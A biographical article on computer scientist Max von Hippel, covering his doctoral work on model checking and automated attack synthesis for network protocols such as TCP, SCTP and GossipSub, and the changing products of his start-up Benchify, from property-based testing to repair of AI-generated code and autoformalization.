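# Max von Hippel: from network protocol verification to Benchify and AI safety

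## Education and the basics of protocol verification

Max von Hippel is an American computer scientist who works on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for stating what a system should do and checking whether it does. He wrote his doctorate on network protocols at Northeastern University in Boston, co-founded the software company Benchify, and has since argued that machine-checked proofs can make the output of untrusted AI systems safer to use. He has taken formal methods from a specialised area of network security into everyday programming and then into the debate on AI safety.

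### Schooling and early research

Von Hippel grew up in Anchorage, Alaska, and took the International Baccalaureate diploma at the United World College in Costa Rica, in the class of 2015. In the school's alumni feature *Max Von Hippel*, he credits it with much personal growth and says he "ended up not becoming an engineer" but took a far more theoretical degree.

Von Hippel began his undergraduate degree in 2015 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where he shared a room with Juan Castaño, his later co-founder, according to Posner in *This tool finds errors in code and suggests how to fix them*. He soon transferred to the University of Arizona in Tucson, where he completed a BS in pure mathematics in the Honors College.

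Von Hippel's undergraduate work led to two papers, both published in 2019 and neither about computer security. One, in *Nature Biotechnology*, presented QIIME 2, software for studying microbiomes (communities of microbes in places such as the gut or soil). He was one of many co-authors. The software turns raw DNA sequence reads into interactive figures, as the tutorial *QIIME 2 Enables Comprehensive End‐to‐End Analysis of Diverse Microbiome Data* explains.

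The other paper, which he wrote as first author with Christopher Harig, estimated how the mass of Iceland's ice cap had changed over the years. They used data from GRACE, a pair of satellites that measured small changes in the Earth's gravity, which weakens slightly where ice melts and runs off. These data are blurred, so the signal from Iceland mixes with that of its surroundings. To address this, they used Slepian functions, mathematical functions that concentrate a signal within a chosen region. GFZ, the German geoscience centre in Potsdam, lists the paper in its bibliography *GRACE and GRACE-FO Related Publications (no abstracts)*.

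The Iceland work overlapped with a NASA internship on the same subject, which von Hippel's home page lists for autumn 2017 and spring 2018. The page also lists a second NASA internship in summer 2018 and one at the US Department of Defense in summer 2019, without giving details of the latter. The second NASA internship involved making ADS-B, the system by which an aircraft broadcasts its own position, work on an F/A-18B jet at supersonic speed.

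In his Khoury College student profile, von Hippel explained why he turned to formal methods after studying mathematics. He loved abstract algebra, and formal methods gave its concepts a practical use. He also liked problems that are hopeless in the worst case but mostly solvable in practice. He pointed out that counterexamples have a value in security that they lack in pure mathematics, because showing that a system lacks a desirable security property can amount to discovering a vulnerability. At the time, he said he wanted to work in a laboratory on the correctness of large critical systems such as space stations.

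### The group at Northeastern

Von Hippel did his doctorate at Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences on a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship. By 2019 he was presenting work on automated attacks at his advisor's lab seminar.

Von Hippel's advisor was Cristina Nita-Rotaru, a professor who works on security, computer networks and distributed systems, and on how they overlap. *The brave new world of computer security* (Singer, 2015) defines a distributed system as a collection of computers that work together to achieve a goal. Nita-Rotaru earned her doctorate at Johns Hopkins University and taught at Purdue University before coming to Boston, where she is the executive director of Northeastern's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute. Her laboratory, NDS2, started at Purdue in 2003 and moved with her in 2015. Its members build systems and protocols meant to stay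 secure, available and fast despite failures, misconfigurations and attacks, and they want both provable guarantees and trials in realistic conditions.

Researchers there were already using machines to search for attacks before von Hippel arrived. Khoury College's page on Cristina Nita-Rotaru lists a 2017 paper on automated attack discovery in software-defined networks and a 2019 paper that used the text of protocol documents to generate test inputs. Von Hippel added a heavier use of logic, working with collaborators from the logic side of the field.

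Tripakis, who joined Northeastern in September 2018, works on verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and synthesis (generating a system from its specification). He had trained at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble and held posts at Berkeley, Cadence Design Systems and Aalto University, according to Khoury College's *Stavros Tripakis*. He co-wrote von Hippel's first paper on attacks against protocols. Pete Manolios, who sat on the doctoral committee, co-created ACL2s, an extended version of the theorem prover ACL2. Kenneth McMillan co-created Ivy, a tool for proving that a protocol never leaves the set of states its designers intended. Lenore Zuck had studied the underlying problem long before, co-writing a 1994 paper on reliable communication over unreliable channels.

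### A protocol small enough to check by hand

A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages. Most Internet protocols are defined in documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes. Under any protocol, messages take time to arrive and can get lost, so no computer in a network can know the present state of the others, as von Hippel explains in his dissertation, *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025).

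Stop-and-Wait is a toy network protocol in which the sender transmits one message and does nothing more until it receives an acknowledgement. One round might move a file from a laptop to a backup server. The laptop sends a request containing the file, the server saves the file and sends a reply, and the laptop deletes its own copy when the reply arrives.

Each of the two computers is a finite state machine, which means it is always in one of a fixed number of states, and fixed rules determine how each event changes its state. The laptop starts in Idle, goes to Waiting when it sends the request, and to Done when it receives a reply. The server starts in Listening, goes to Saving when the request arrives, and to Saved when it has stored the file and sent its reply. A run is one possible history of the whole system, from the starting states onward.

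A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour a system must have. Here it consists of two properties:

- Whenever the laptop is Done, the server is Saved.
- Whenever the laptop is Waiting, it will at some later point be Done.

Von Hippel writes such statements in linear temporal logic, where these two become G(done → saved) and G(waiting → F done). G means "at every step from now on" and F means "at this step or some later one". The first is a safety property because a finite part of a run can violate it. Once the laptop has deleted a file that the server does not have, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. The second is a liveness property, which only an infinite run can violate, because after any finite number of steps the reply might still come.

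Three runs show the difference. Each cell gives the state of the laptop first and that of the server second.

| Step | Ordinary run | Lost request | Forged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Idle, Listening | Idle, Listening | Idle, Listening |
| 1 | Laptop sends request: Waiting, Listening | Laptop sends request: Waiting, Listening | Laptop sends request: Waiting, Listening |
| 2 | Request arrives: Waiting, Saving | Network drops request: Waiting, Listening | Attacker sends a false reply: Waiting, Listening |
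| 3 | Server saves and replies: Waiting, Saved | Nothing more happens | Laptop accepts it: Done, Listening |
| 4 | Reply arrives: Done, Saved | | |

The ordinary run satisfies both properties. If the request is lost, the laptop waits forever, which violates liveness, but it still has its file, so safety holds. With the forged reply, the laptop stops waiting, so liveness holds, but it has deleted a file that the server has not saved. If the designer had written down only the liveness property, this run would have counted as correct. In *Automated Attacker Synthesis for Distributed Protocols*, von Hippel, Vick and colleagues (2020) say that protocols should withstand both benign malfunctions, like the lost request, and attacks, like the forged reply.

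Writing the specification is a good part of the work of verifying protocols in actual use. Von Hippel observes that many of these protocols have no mathematical specification, and their RFCs leave the goals implicit or scatter them across passing remarks. Someone has to read the RFC closely and decide what the protocol was supposed to guarantee.

### Testing, searching and proving

Engineers usually look for faults by testing. An engineer might connect a laptop to a server, run the protocol a thousand times and see a thousand files arrive. Each test examines only one run, and on a good office network all thousand may well match the first column above. The lost request turns up only if the network drops a message or the engineer makes it drop one, and the forged reply only if somebody thinks to forge one. A failed test reveals a fault, but passed tests don't show what would happen in the runs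 nobody tried.

Model checking replaces the sample with an exhaustive search. The engineer writes a model of the system, a simplified description with finitely many states, and a program explores every state that the model can reach. In the example, the laptop and the server have three states each. If the network holds at most one message in each direction, each direction has two states (empty or occupied), which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The system can reach only five of them if the network never fails, and seven if it can drop messages. The two additional combinations are dead ends, one where the request has been lost and one where the reply has been lost.

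SPIN, the model checker that von Hippel used, finds such dead ends by translating the property into a second machine, a Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly those infinite sequences that violate the property. It then looks for a sequence that the protocol can produce and the automaton accepts. If there is none, the property holds in every run of the model. Otherwise, SPIN returns that run as a counterexample. For a liveness property, the counterexample typically has the shape of a lasso, with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. In the lost-request run, the loop is the single state in which the laptop waits and the server listens.

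The search is automatic, but each component the engineer adds to the model multiplies the number of states. Researchers call this state-space explosion, and because of it von Hippel does not expect the method to cope with large distributed systems. Some systems have infinitely many states. If the laptop numbers its files 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, an exhaustive search never ends.

Interactive theorem provers, such as ACL2 and Lean, can be used in these cases. Such a program helps a person write a proof and checks every step. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a letter on AI safety published by SoTA Letters, von Hippel calls it "a symbol-wrangling machine". The simplest provers only check a proof that a person has written in full, while others find many of the steps automatically. In his experience, most provers still occasionally require the user to justify something that looks obvious.

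The standard way to prove a property of a protocol is by induction over its steps. One shows that a statement is true at the start and that no single step can make it false. The statement is then always true, however long the protocol runs and however many states it has. Such a statement is called an inductive invariant.

The safety property of the backup protocol, as it stands, does not pass. Consider the step in which the laptop receives a reply and becomes Done. To conclude that the server is Saved one would have to know that replies travel only after the server has saved, and the property is silent about replies in transit. The remedy is to prove something stronger: *if a reply is in transit or the laptop is Done, then the server is Saved.* At the start there is no reply and the laptop is Idle, so the statement holds. Five kinds of step can follow:

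1. The laptop sends its request. This creates no reply and does not make the laptop Done.
2. The request reaches the server, which moves from Listening to Saving. It was not Saved before, so by assumption there was no reply in transit and the laptop was not Done, and neither has changed.
3. The server saves the file and sends a reply. Now a reply is in transit, and the server is Saved.
4. The laptop receives the reply and becomes Done. The reply was in transit, so the server was already Saved.
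5. The network drops a message, which can only remove a reply.

The stronger statement therefore holds in every run, and it implies the safety property. The proof does not establish liveness, which still fails if the network drops the request. If the laptop resends its request after a while, liveness can hold too, but only if we assume that the network does not drop every copy.

An attacker adds a sixth kind of step, in which a reply enters the network although the server has sent nothing. The induction fails at this step, which suggests how to repair the protocol. The laptop can put a fresh random number in each request and ignore any reply that does not repeat it. An attacker who cannot read the traffic would have to guess the number, so if the model ignores lucky guesses, the proof works again for replies with the right number. But an attacker on the line between the two computers can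 copy the number from the request, so the repaired protocol is no safer than the original against that attacker.

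## Doctoral research: finding attacks and proving properties

Von Hippel's dissertation is dated 4 November 2025. Nita-Rotaru, Manolios and Guevara Noubir sat on the committee, along with Joseph Kiniry of the research company Galois, where von Hippel was an intern in autumn 2023. Part of the dissertation covers software that automatically finds attacks on protocols, and the rest covers proofs of how protocols behave when nobody attacks them. Most of the dissertation is based on co-authored papers, and von Hippel states in each chapter what he contributed.

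### Constructing an attacker

In the backup example, somebody had to think of forging a reply. Attack synthesis automates that step. Given a model of a protocol and a property, a program constructs an attacker that makes the protocol violate the property. Von Hippel and colleagues described the method in their 2020 paper. He defined the problem with help from Tripakis, invented the solution, and wrote the proofs and most of the code.

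The method starts from a threat model, which has three parts:

- P, the components that the attacker cannot change.
- Q, the component that the attacker replaces, with a list of the messages it can send and receive.
- φ, a property that P and Q together satisfy as long as Q is honest.

In the backup protocol, P could be the laptop and the server, and Q the line that carries replies to the laptop. Let φ be the safety property that the server is Saved whenever the laptop is Done, which holds as long as the line works as specified. An attacker is a program that replaces Q, uses only Q's messages, and makes φ fail in at least one run. It must also be deterministic, so that a programmer could turn it into working code.

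There are far too many such programs to try them one by one. Von Hippel and colleagues instead replace Q with a process they call a daisy. It has a single state, and at any moment it can send or receive any message on Q's list, so it can do whatever any attacker could do. The rest is ordinary model checking:

1. The model checker searches for a run in which P and the daisy violate φ.
2. If there is none, no attacker exists for this threat model.
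3. If there is one, the tool keeps only the steps in which the daisy took part and turns them into a program.

For the backup protocol, the search returns the run in which a reply reaches the laptop while the server is still Listening. In that run, the daisy only delivers the reply, so the attacker is a program with one instruction.

An attacker built this way might have to keep attacking forever. To get one that stops, von Hippel and his coauthors use a daisy that can turn into the honest Q, and they search for runs in which it turns into Q and φ still fails. The resulting attacker behaves maliciously for a finite time and then behaves like Q.

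Von Hippel and his coauthors proved that the method is sound, meaning that every attacker it returns works, and complete, meaning that it finds an attacker whenever one exists. Both results assume a model checker with the same guarantees and enough time and memory. They apply to attackers that succeed in some runs, depending on what the other components do. The 2020 paper left open how to construct attackers that succeed in every run, a problem von Hippel considers more academic than practical.

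He implemented the method in Korg, a tool of about 700 lines of Python that uses SPIN for the search. He named it after a music synthesizer with an "attack" setting on one of its knobs.

### Results for TCP and DCCP

The first case study was TCP, the protocol that delivers most Internet data reliably and in order. Von Hippel modelled its handshake, the exchange of messages that opens and closes a connection. He used SPIN to confirm that the model satisfied four properties when nobody interfered, so any later failure had to come from the attacker. In the dissertation he tested three kinds of attacker: an off-path attacker, who can send messages in another computer's name but cannot read or block traffic; an evil server, which is one of the two communicating computers; and an on-path attacker, who controls the line between them.

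Korg found attacks on all four properties. One property forbids half-open connections, in which one computer has the connection open and the other does not. Korg took seconds on a laptop for each of three properties. It took between one and four hours for the property that the two computers never get stuck, because its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the property.

These were known attack strategies, so the study supports the method but reveals little about new dangers to TCP. The model also omits sequence numbers, the counters that TCP attaches to its data, one of which a real off-path attacker would usually have to guess. TCP was not designed to withstand an on-path attacker.

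Korg also searched for attacks on DCCP, a relative of TCP for uses such as telephony, where speed matters more than complete delivery. It found no way for any of the three attackers to trap a computer in an endless loop of the kind von Hippel had specified. Some of the attacks it found were very long. In one, the attacker leads one computer through 55 connection attempts and the other through 40 before the two reach a forbidden combination of states. SPIN can look for the shortest violating run instead, but this takes considerably longer.

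### Extracting models from written standards

All of this work depends on a model that somebody has to write. Maria Leonor Pacheco, von Hippel, Ben Weintraub, Dan Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru tried to automate that step as well in *Automated Attack Synthesis by Extracting Finite State Machines from Protocol Specification Documents* (2022). Von Hippel explained in *Formally verifying protocols from textual specifications* (2022), a post on a blog for network operators, that Pacheco and Goldwasser worked on language processing at Purdue. He wrote the hand-made models, the properties and the algorithm that extracts the state machine.

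The software first learns representations of technical words from a large body of text. It then translates the RFC into an intermediate language shared by all protocols, without having trained on the protocol the RFC describes. Finally, fixed rules turn that translation into a state machine.

The resulting machines for TCP and DCCP were incomplete and contained mistakes, yet Korg found attacks on them that also succeeded against the hand-written models. A faulty model can be good enough for finding attacks because one can try each attack on a better model and discard those that fail. But if Korg finds nothing in a faulty model, the protocol may still have a flaw in a part that the extraction missed.

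### Checking a patch for SCTP

SCTP is a newer transport protocol that carries data for browser-based calls, among other things. Each side of an SCTP connection has a random verification tag, and messages must carry the right tag, so an outsider who cannot read the traffic should be unable to interfere. A vulnerability made public in 2021, CVE-2021-3772, let an outsider close other people's connections without knowing the tags. It arose because the standard did not specify the tag for one kind of error message, and some programmers had filled that gap in an unsafe way.

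A new version of the standard, RFC 9260, closed the gap. *A Formal Analysis of SCTP* (Ginesin, von Hippel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the patch worked and whether it introduced new flaws. Von Hippel co-wrote the models, the properties and more than half of the paper. Another co-author, Michael Tüxen of FH Münster, also co-wrote RFC 9260.

They derived ten properties from the standard, including that both sides eventually reach the closed state once either starts to close a connection, and that a half-open connection never lasts forever. With the patch switched off, Korg found a variant of the known attack after 86 minutes. With the patch on, it searched the whole model and found no off-path attack. The patch did not change what the evil server or the on-path attacker could do, so by these ten properties it made nothing worse.

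Von Hippel writes in the dissertation that this proves the patch resolves the vulnerability. *A Formal Analysis of SCTP* states more carefully that "the attack does not exist in the patched model". The difference matters for Linux because its developers adopted a remedy that the proof doesn't cover, while FreeBSD uses the one in RFC 9260.

The team then read RFC 9260 for further gaps and found two ambiguous passages. In one, a reader could take the word "its" to refer to the wrong computer, and a program written that way would allow half-open connections. Neither Linux nor FreeBSD contained this mistake, and the proposed clarification has not led to a correction. The other passage did not make clear whether a computer should check the tag before or after its other checks. Using Korg, the team showed that the wrong order would let an outsider disrupt an attempt to connect. The SCTP committee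 accepted the proposed wording as Erratum 7852, which requires a computer to check the tag before doing anything else with a message. The paper won the Applied Networking Research Prize.

### GossipSub and Ethereum

Korg can't handle large networks because of state-space explosion. GossipSub is a protocol for such networks, and computers in the cryptocurrency systems Ethereum and Filecoin use it to pass messages from neighbour to neighbour. To deal with neighbours that don't cooperate, each computer scores its neighbours on their behaviour and prunes those that score badly. Each application chooses the parameters of the score function.

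In *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (2022), Ankit Kumar, von Hippel, Manolios and Nita-Rotaru modelled the whole protocol in the theorem prover ACL2s. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They turned the prose specification into formal security properties and checked these against the parameters of the two applications. Filecoin's parameters satisfied every property, but Ethereum's did not, because a computer could withhold every message on a topic indefinitely without its neighbours ever recognising it as misbehaving. They could construct such an attack for an Ethereum network of any size and shape.

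The fault was in the configuration, since the same protocol passed with Filecoin's parameters. The Ethereum Foundation and Protocol Labs, where GossipSub's developers work, agreed with the findings. The developers also endorsed the model as a formal specification. Von Hippel lists an entry from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for this work. Writing the model took about as much effort as implementing the protocol would have. A companion paper, *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s*, won the best student paper award at the 2023 ACL2 workshop.

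In the same year, von Hippel co-wrote two papers with Kacper Wardega and others on teams of robots in which some members misbehave. One paper presents a protocol in which robots accuse one another and block the accused.

### Proving what a timeout measures

A sender that receives no acknowledgement must wait for some time before it resends a packet. If it waits too briefly, it floods the network with needless copies, and if it waits too long, it reacts late to congestion. To set the wait, it measures the round-trip time, from sending a packet to receiving the acknowledgement. Suppose it sends a packet at time 3, resends it at time 6, and receives an acknowledgement at time 7. The round trip took 4 units if the acknowledgement answers the first copy and 1 unit if it answers the second, and the sender has no way to determine which. Karn's Algorithm, in wide use since 1987, discards such ambiguous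 measurements.

In *A Formal Analysis of Karn's Algorithm* (2023), von Hippel, McMillan, Nita-Rotaru and Zuck proved how the remaining measurements relate to true round-trip times. One acknowledgement can cover several packets, and the measured time is the longest true round-trip time among them. If acknowledgements arrive in order and without loss, it is the round-trip time of the earliest of those packets. They checked the proofs in Ivy, assuming that the network may lose, duplicate or reorder messages but never invents or corrupts them, and that the receiver acknowledges every packet. Some variants of TCP delay their acknowledgements, so the results may not apply to them. The paper won the best paper award at the NETYS conference.

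The sender then turns the measurements into a timeout by the formulas of RFC 6298. It keeps two running figures, a smoothed round-trip time and a variation. Suppose these stand at 100 ms and 10 ms, and a new sample of 140 ms comes in. With the usual weights of 1/8 and 1/4, the update is:

- Smoothed time: 7/8 × 100 + 1/8 × 140 = 105 ms
- Variation: 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × |100 − 140| = 17.5 ms
- Timeout: 105 + 4 × 17.5 = 175 ms

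This is the value before the system applies any minimum. If the resolution of the sender's clock is larger than 4 × 17.5, the formula uses the resolution instead of that term.

Von Hippel modeled these formulas and wrote the proofs alone, in ACL2s, apart from a sketch by McMillan for one limit. He assumed that all samples from some point on lie within r of a central value c. The bounds on the smoothed time then converge to c − r and c + r, and the upper bound on the variation converges to 2r. They converge because each update multiplies the influence of the old value by 7/8 or 3/4, so that influence fades.

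To complete the proof, he had to show that the powers of any fraction between 0 and 1 tend to zero. The textbook proof uses logarithms, which are often irrational, and ACL2s has no irrational numbers. One replacement proof took 408 lines, and another took 122. The shorter one uses the fact that a fraction p/q below 1 is at most p/(p + 1). Raising p/(p + 1) to the power p gives at most 1/2, so every p multiplications at least halve the result. *A Case Study in Analytic Protocol Analysis in ACL2* (2023) describes this work and took second place for best student paper at the ACL2 workshop.

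Von Hippel showed that a sender on a stable network can keep timing out forever. In his example, 99 samples in a row are 60 ms and every hundredth is 75 ms. During each run of equal samples, the variation shrinks almost to zero and the timeout settles close to 60 ms, so the hundredth reply comes too late. In practice the sender would resend the packet, and Karn's Algorithm would then discard the 75 ms sample. But the timeout would stay near 60 ms, so the next slow reply would be late too. A more serious objection is that the model leaves out the minimum timeout of one second that RFC 6298 recommends, which would prevent every timeout in this example.

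The dissertation also contains an analysis of Go-Back-N that von Hippel did alone. In this protocol, the sender may transmit N packets before it needs an acknowledgement. If none arrives in time, it starts again from the first unacknowledged packet. He proved that every packet received can be useful if the sender doesn't exceed the network's speed, and he derived a formula for the share that are useful when it does. Suppose the sender transmits bursts of 10 packets into a queue that holds 20, and the network forwards 5 after each burst. The queue then holds 5, 10 and 15 packets after the first three bursts. Only 5 packets of the fourth burst fit, the rest are dropped, and the receiver ignores everything after the gap. With N = 100, 35 of every 100 packets received are useful. The formula assumes that packets are of equal size and that nothing else causes loss or reordering.

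### Does security require correctness?

Von Hippel defines the correctness of a protocol as the negation of the attacker's goal. A protocol is correct if φ holds when nobody attacks, and secure if φ holds whatever program replaces Q. The honest Q is one of those programs, so every secure protocol is correct. A correct protocol can still be insecure, as the forged reply in the backup protocol shows.

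The argument works only if "correct" and "secure" refer to the same property. If the backup program draws its progress bar wrongly, it is incorrect, but the error does not help an attacker. The slogan that secure software must be correct is therefore true only if "correct" means free of bugs that break a property on which security depends.

A list of properties can also omit something important. An eavesdropper who copies every file on its way to the server violates neither property of the backup protocol, but the files' owner would hardly consider the protocol secure. Von Hippel did not check the handshakes for secrecy, which other tools, such as Tamarin and ProVerif, specialise in. A proof of security depends on having the right list of properties, and for the handshakes von Hippel had to infer that list from the RFCs.

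It is also only as good as the model. Korg and SPIN examine a description of the protocol, so they can miss mistakes in the code that implements it. The handshake models ignore probability, so an attack that needs an extremely lucky guess counts the same as one that works half the time. They are also separate from the models of timeouts and Go-Back-N, so none of the models would reveal a flaw that arises only when these parts interact. More detail would help, but too much would cause state-space explosion. Von Hippel writes that full assurance would require a complete specification and an argument that the simplified model represents the protocol accurately.

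Few engineers have time for that. Even the small handshake models took a long time to write and validate. Von Hippel ends the dissertation by saying that the biggest obstacle to wider use of formal methods is that they are "simply hard to use".

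## Benchify: making formal methods usable by ordinary programmers

By the time von Hippel finished his dissertation, he had spent about three years trying to make formal methods easier to use. He and Juan Castaño founded Benchify in 2024 to let ordinary programmers benefit from these methods without learning them. The company has changed its product more than once. Each version had to deal with the need for somebody to state what the software is supposed to do, a problem familiar from his protocol work.

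### From Galois to a company

During his internship at Galois in autumn 2023, von Hippel worked on a project called DETECT. He describes it on his home page as part of HARDEN, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. By then he and Castaño were already developing the tool that became Benchify.

The two had roomed together at Dartmouth in an entrepreneurship-themed dormitory. After von Hippel left for Arizona, they kept discussing business ideas by phone, with von Hippel considering what was technically possible and Castaño what could make money. Castaño studied economics and human-centred design, and later bought and sold a business and advised on deals at the consultancy McKinsey, according to Y Combinator's *Benchify*. He became Benchify's chief executive, and von Hippel its chief technology officer (CTO).

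In 2022, Castaño began an MBA at MIT and joined Sandbox, the university's entrepreneurship programme. According to Posner, von Hippel came to the sessions at first just to help a friend. They interviewed dozens of engineers and project managers. Von Hippel got the impression that people were writing back-end code (the part of a program that runs on a server) full of bugs. The engineers hated writing tests, and the tests they wrote didn't reliably find problems.

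He told Posner that formal methods were too hard even for people with computer science degrees. He concluded that programmers didn't need better theory, and said the company would work on "making existing formal methods available to normal software engineers". Anyone who could read a simple Python test should be able to understand the tool's results, even if they had never heard of formal methods.

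The venture capital firm NFX invested in April 2024 and the start-up incubator Y Combinator in May. Together they put in more than half a million dollars, enough to pay both founders full time for two years. Von Hippel had thought he would need to hide the academic side of the work from investors, but they either knew computer science or brought in people who did. He noticed that academic funders often look for confidence in one specific plan, whereas investors wanted to hear how the founders would change course if the market responded badly.

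Von Hippel planned to defend his dissertation in July 2024, and Benchify's launch post from that year credits him with a PhD. But his home page dates the dissertation to 2025.

### Testing a rule instead of an example

Programmers usually test a function with unit tests, each of which checks the result for an input that somebody picked by hand. In property-based testing, the programmer states a general rule about the function, and software tries the rule on many generated inputs. Suppose a programmer writes this Python function to sort the scores in a game:

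```python
def sort_scores(scores):
    return sorted(set(scores))
```

The function has a bug. Python's `set` discards duplicates, so if two players have the same score, it appears only once in the result. A unit test with the input [3, 1, 2] expects [1, 2, 3] and passes. A property-based test could use two rules:

- **Order:** no number in the output is larger than the number after it.
- **Contents:** every number occurs as often in the output as in the input.

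The test needs both. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies Order, and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies Contents.

Suppose the software generates the list [7, −2, 7, 15]. The function returns [−2, 7, 15], which satisfies Order but violates Contents. The software now simplifies the input for as long as the test still fails:

1. It removes −2 and 15. The input [7, 7] still fails.
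2. It removes one of the sevens. The input [7] passes, so it puts the seven back.
3. It replaces both sevens with zeros. The input [0, 0] still fails, because the function returns [0].

The result, [0, 0], is a minimal counterexample. No shorter list breaks the rule, and the programmer can see at once that duplicates cause the failure.

In its 2024 launch post, Benchify promised to do all of this automatically, including writing the rules. The tool would first produce a "logical blueprint" of how the code was meant to work. It would then run the code on thousands of generated inputs, report minimal counterexamples and turn each one into a unit test. For the sorting function, that test would check that the input [0, 0] returns [0, 0]. The tool would also propose a fix and run the same tests on it.

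The beta version handled one isolated Python function at a time, and the founders planned to add JavaScript, Java and C#. Users could check five functions a day for free or pay for unlimited use. The version that Benchify launched with Y Combinator posted its results as a comment on a pull request, a proposed change to a team's shared code.

Benchify advertised this as formal methods, and the PyPI listing for its early Python package, *Benchify API*, has the tagline "Formal code intelligence". The rules can be as precise as the properties in von Hippel's protocol models, but the launch post describes only tests, not proofs or exhaustive search.

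The blueprint is the hardest part to automate because it depends on what the programmer wants. If the programmer wanted a list of the distinct scores, the sorting function is correct and the Contents rule is wrong. Von Hippel and Castaño therefore designed the tool to infer the programmer's goal, and to report nothing if a proposed patch would not improve the code. But the tool has to infer that goal largely from the code, which may contain the bug it is looking for.

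### What only a proof would establish

If a property-based test fails and the rule is right, the function certainly has a bug, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the function is correct. For example, a sorting function might work perfectly except that it loses the number 123,456,789. If the software tests it on 10,000 lists of ten random 32-bit integers, it draws 100,000 values from about 4.3 billion possibilities, so the chance of drawing that number is about 1 in 43,000. Good testing tools favour values that often trigger bugs, such as 0 or the largest possible integer, but this doesn't help with an arbitrary number in the middle.

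A proof covers every list. Insertion sort sets the first number aside, sorts the rest of the list in the same way, and then inserts the first number where it belongs. One first proves that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list ordered and adds exactly that number. The empty list satisfies both rules, and if the method works for lists of some length, it also works for lists with one more number. It therefore works for all lists. For the function that loses 123,456,789, the proof would fail at the insertion step.

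When Benchify started, such proofs took far too much work for most software, so testing was a sensible compromise. They now take much less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. Claude also found bugs that nobody had noticed for years. Anthropic, which did this work with the company Theorem, notes that formal verification of software used to take experts years. The proofs cover only those security properties, not everything users expect a library to do.

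### From code review to code repair

In 2025, Benchify switched from reviewing code to repairing code written by AI. Testing a function automatically requires a test harness, code that prepares the inputs, calls the function and checks the result. Benchify used a language model to write its harnesses, but according to its 2025 launch post, they were unreliable and kept breaking the product. Conversations with customers convinced the founders that the AI-generated code itself was the more urgent problem.

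*How to solve secure program synthesis* (von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. In a footnote, von Hippel attributes the change to the messiness of ordinary software, which depends on many outside services and often has no clear standard of correctness.

The two explanations fit together. A sorting function needs only a list, and everybody agrees on what sorting means. A function that charges a customer's card uses a payment company's service and a database, and the harness has to imitate both. If it imitates them badly, the tool reports a bug that doesn't exist. It is also less obvious what the function should do. For example, if the payment company doesn't answer, trying again risks charging the customer twice.

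Anthropic has also used an AI agent for property-based testing, and the agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. So the idea behind Benchify's first product can work. But Anthropic's researchers carefully reviewed the reports before sending any to the libraries' maintainers, to avoid false alarms. It is also easier to say what a mathematical library like NumPy should do than what a messaging app should do.

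Benchify's new customers ran services that generate apps or websites and execute the code before any human has looked at it. Such code can contain ordinary errors, like a missing bracket, and mistakes specific to AI, like a placeholder comment where the rest of the code should be. Customers could ask the model to correct its mistakes, but this takes time and can lead to endless retries.

Benchify instead used static analysis, which examines code without running it, together with a library of repair strategies for different kinds of bugs. By the company's account, the tool works as follows:

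1. An analysis engine finds the bugs and passes each to suitable strategies.
2. The strategies produce candidate repairs.
3. The engine analyses each candidate again and selects the best, provided that it strictly improves the code.
4. The tool repeats the process where necessary, since fixing one bug can make it possible to fix another.

Benchify claimed that all this took about a second, while a sandbox, the isolated environment where customers run generated code, could take 30 to 120 seconds just to start.

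The tool no longer had to infer what each programmer wanted. Building and starting mean the same thing for every program, so no one has to write a specification for each one. But checking only for these gives a weaker guarantee. In October 2025, Benchify's home page displayed a small web component that used the variables `name` and `count` without defining them. The repaired version set `name` to "User" and `count` to 1. The component could now run, but it would greet every visitor with "Hello User!", which is probably not what its author intended. According to a job advert that was online in November 2025, Benchify made sure that generated code "always builds" and would add safeguards for correctness and security later.

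### Autoformalization and healthcare contracts

By April 2026, von Hippel's home page described Benchify as an "autoformalization startup". Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal statements or code into a formal language in which things can be proved. It can turn a property-based test into a statement about all inputs. In the theorem prover Lean, the Contents rule for the sorting function would look like this:

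```lean
theorem contents (scores : List Int) :
    (sortScores scores).Perm scores := by sorry
```

This states that for every list of integers, the output is a rearrangement of the input. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. No proof exists for the function that discards duplicates, because the statement is false for the input [0, 0].

*FVSpec* (Dougherty et al., 2026) carried out such translations on 11,039 property-based tests collected from real Python projects. Three AI agents translated the tests into Lean to create a benchmark for AI systems that write proofs. The translation is difficult because it requires a model of how Python behaves, and because the agents have to extract a logical rule from a test that is itself a small program. If they get the rule wrong, even a correct proof will establish the wrong thing. The work took place at Galois, which credits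 Benchify with collaborating and Castaño with setting up the database and servers. Benchify also supported a larger dataset of such tests, which von Hippel, Boehs and Ginesin published as *RealPBT* (2026).

In May 2026, two company directories described a quite different business. According to Altss' *Benchify*, the company makes healthcare contracts executable, so that software can apply their terms to audits and claims. According to G2's *Benchify*, the software checks each payment in less than a second and traces the result to a clause of the contract. Suppose a contract sets the price of an operation at $1,000 and raises it by 3% from January 2026. The software would turn this clause into a rule. If an insurer then paid $1,000 for an operation in February, the software would report the payment as $30 short.

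This would count as autoformalization in a broad sense, although it involves calculating payments rather than proving theorems. It would also ease the first product's problem, because the two parties have already written down what each owes the other. But they wrote it in prose, and a clause can be as ambiguous as the passages von Hippel and his colleagues found in the SCTP standard.

Nobody outside the company appears to have published an evaluation of any of Benchify's products. Its page on G2, a software review site, had no user reviews in May 2026. The claims about speed and reliability therefore come from Benchify alone.

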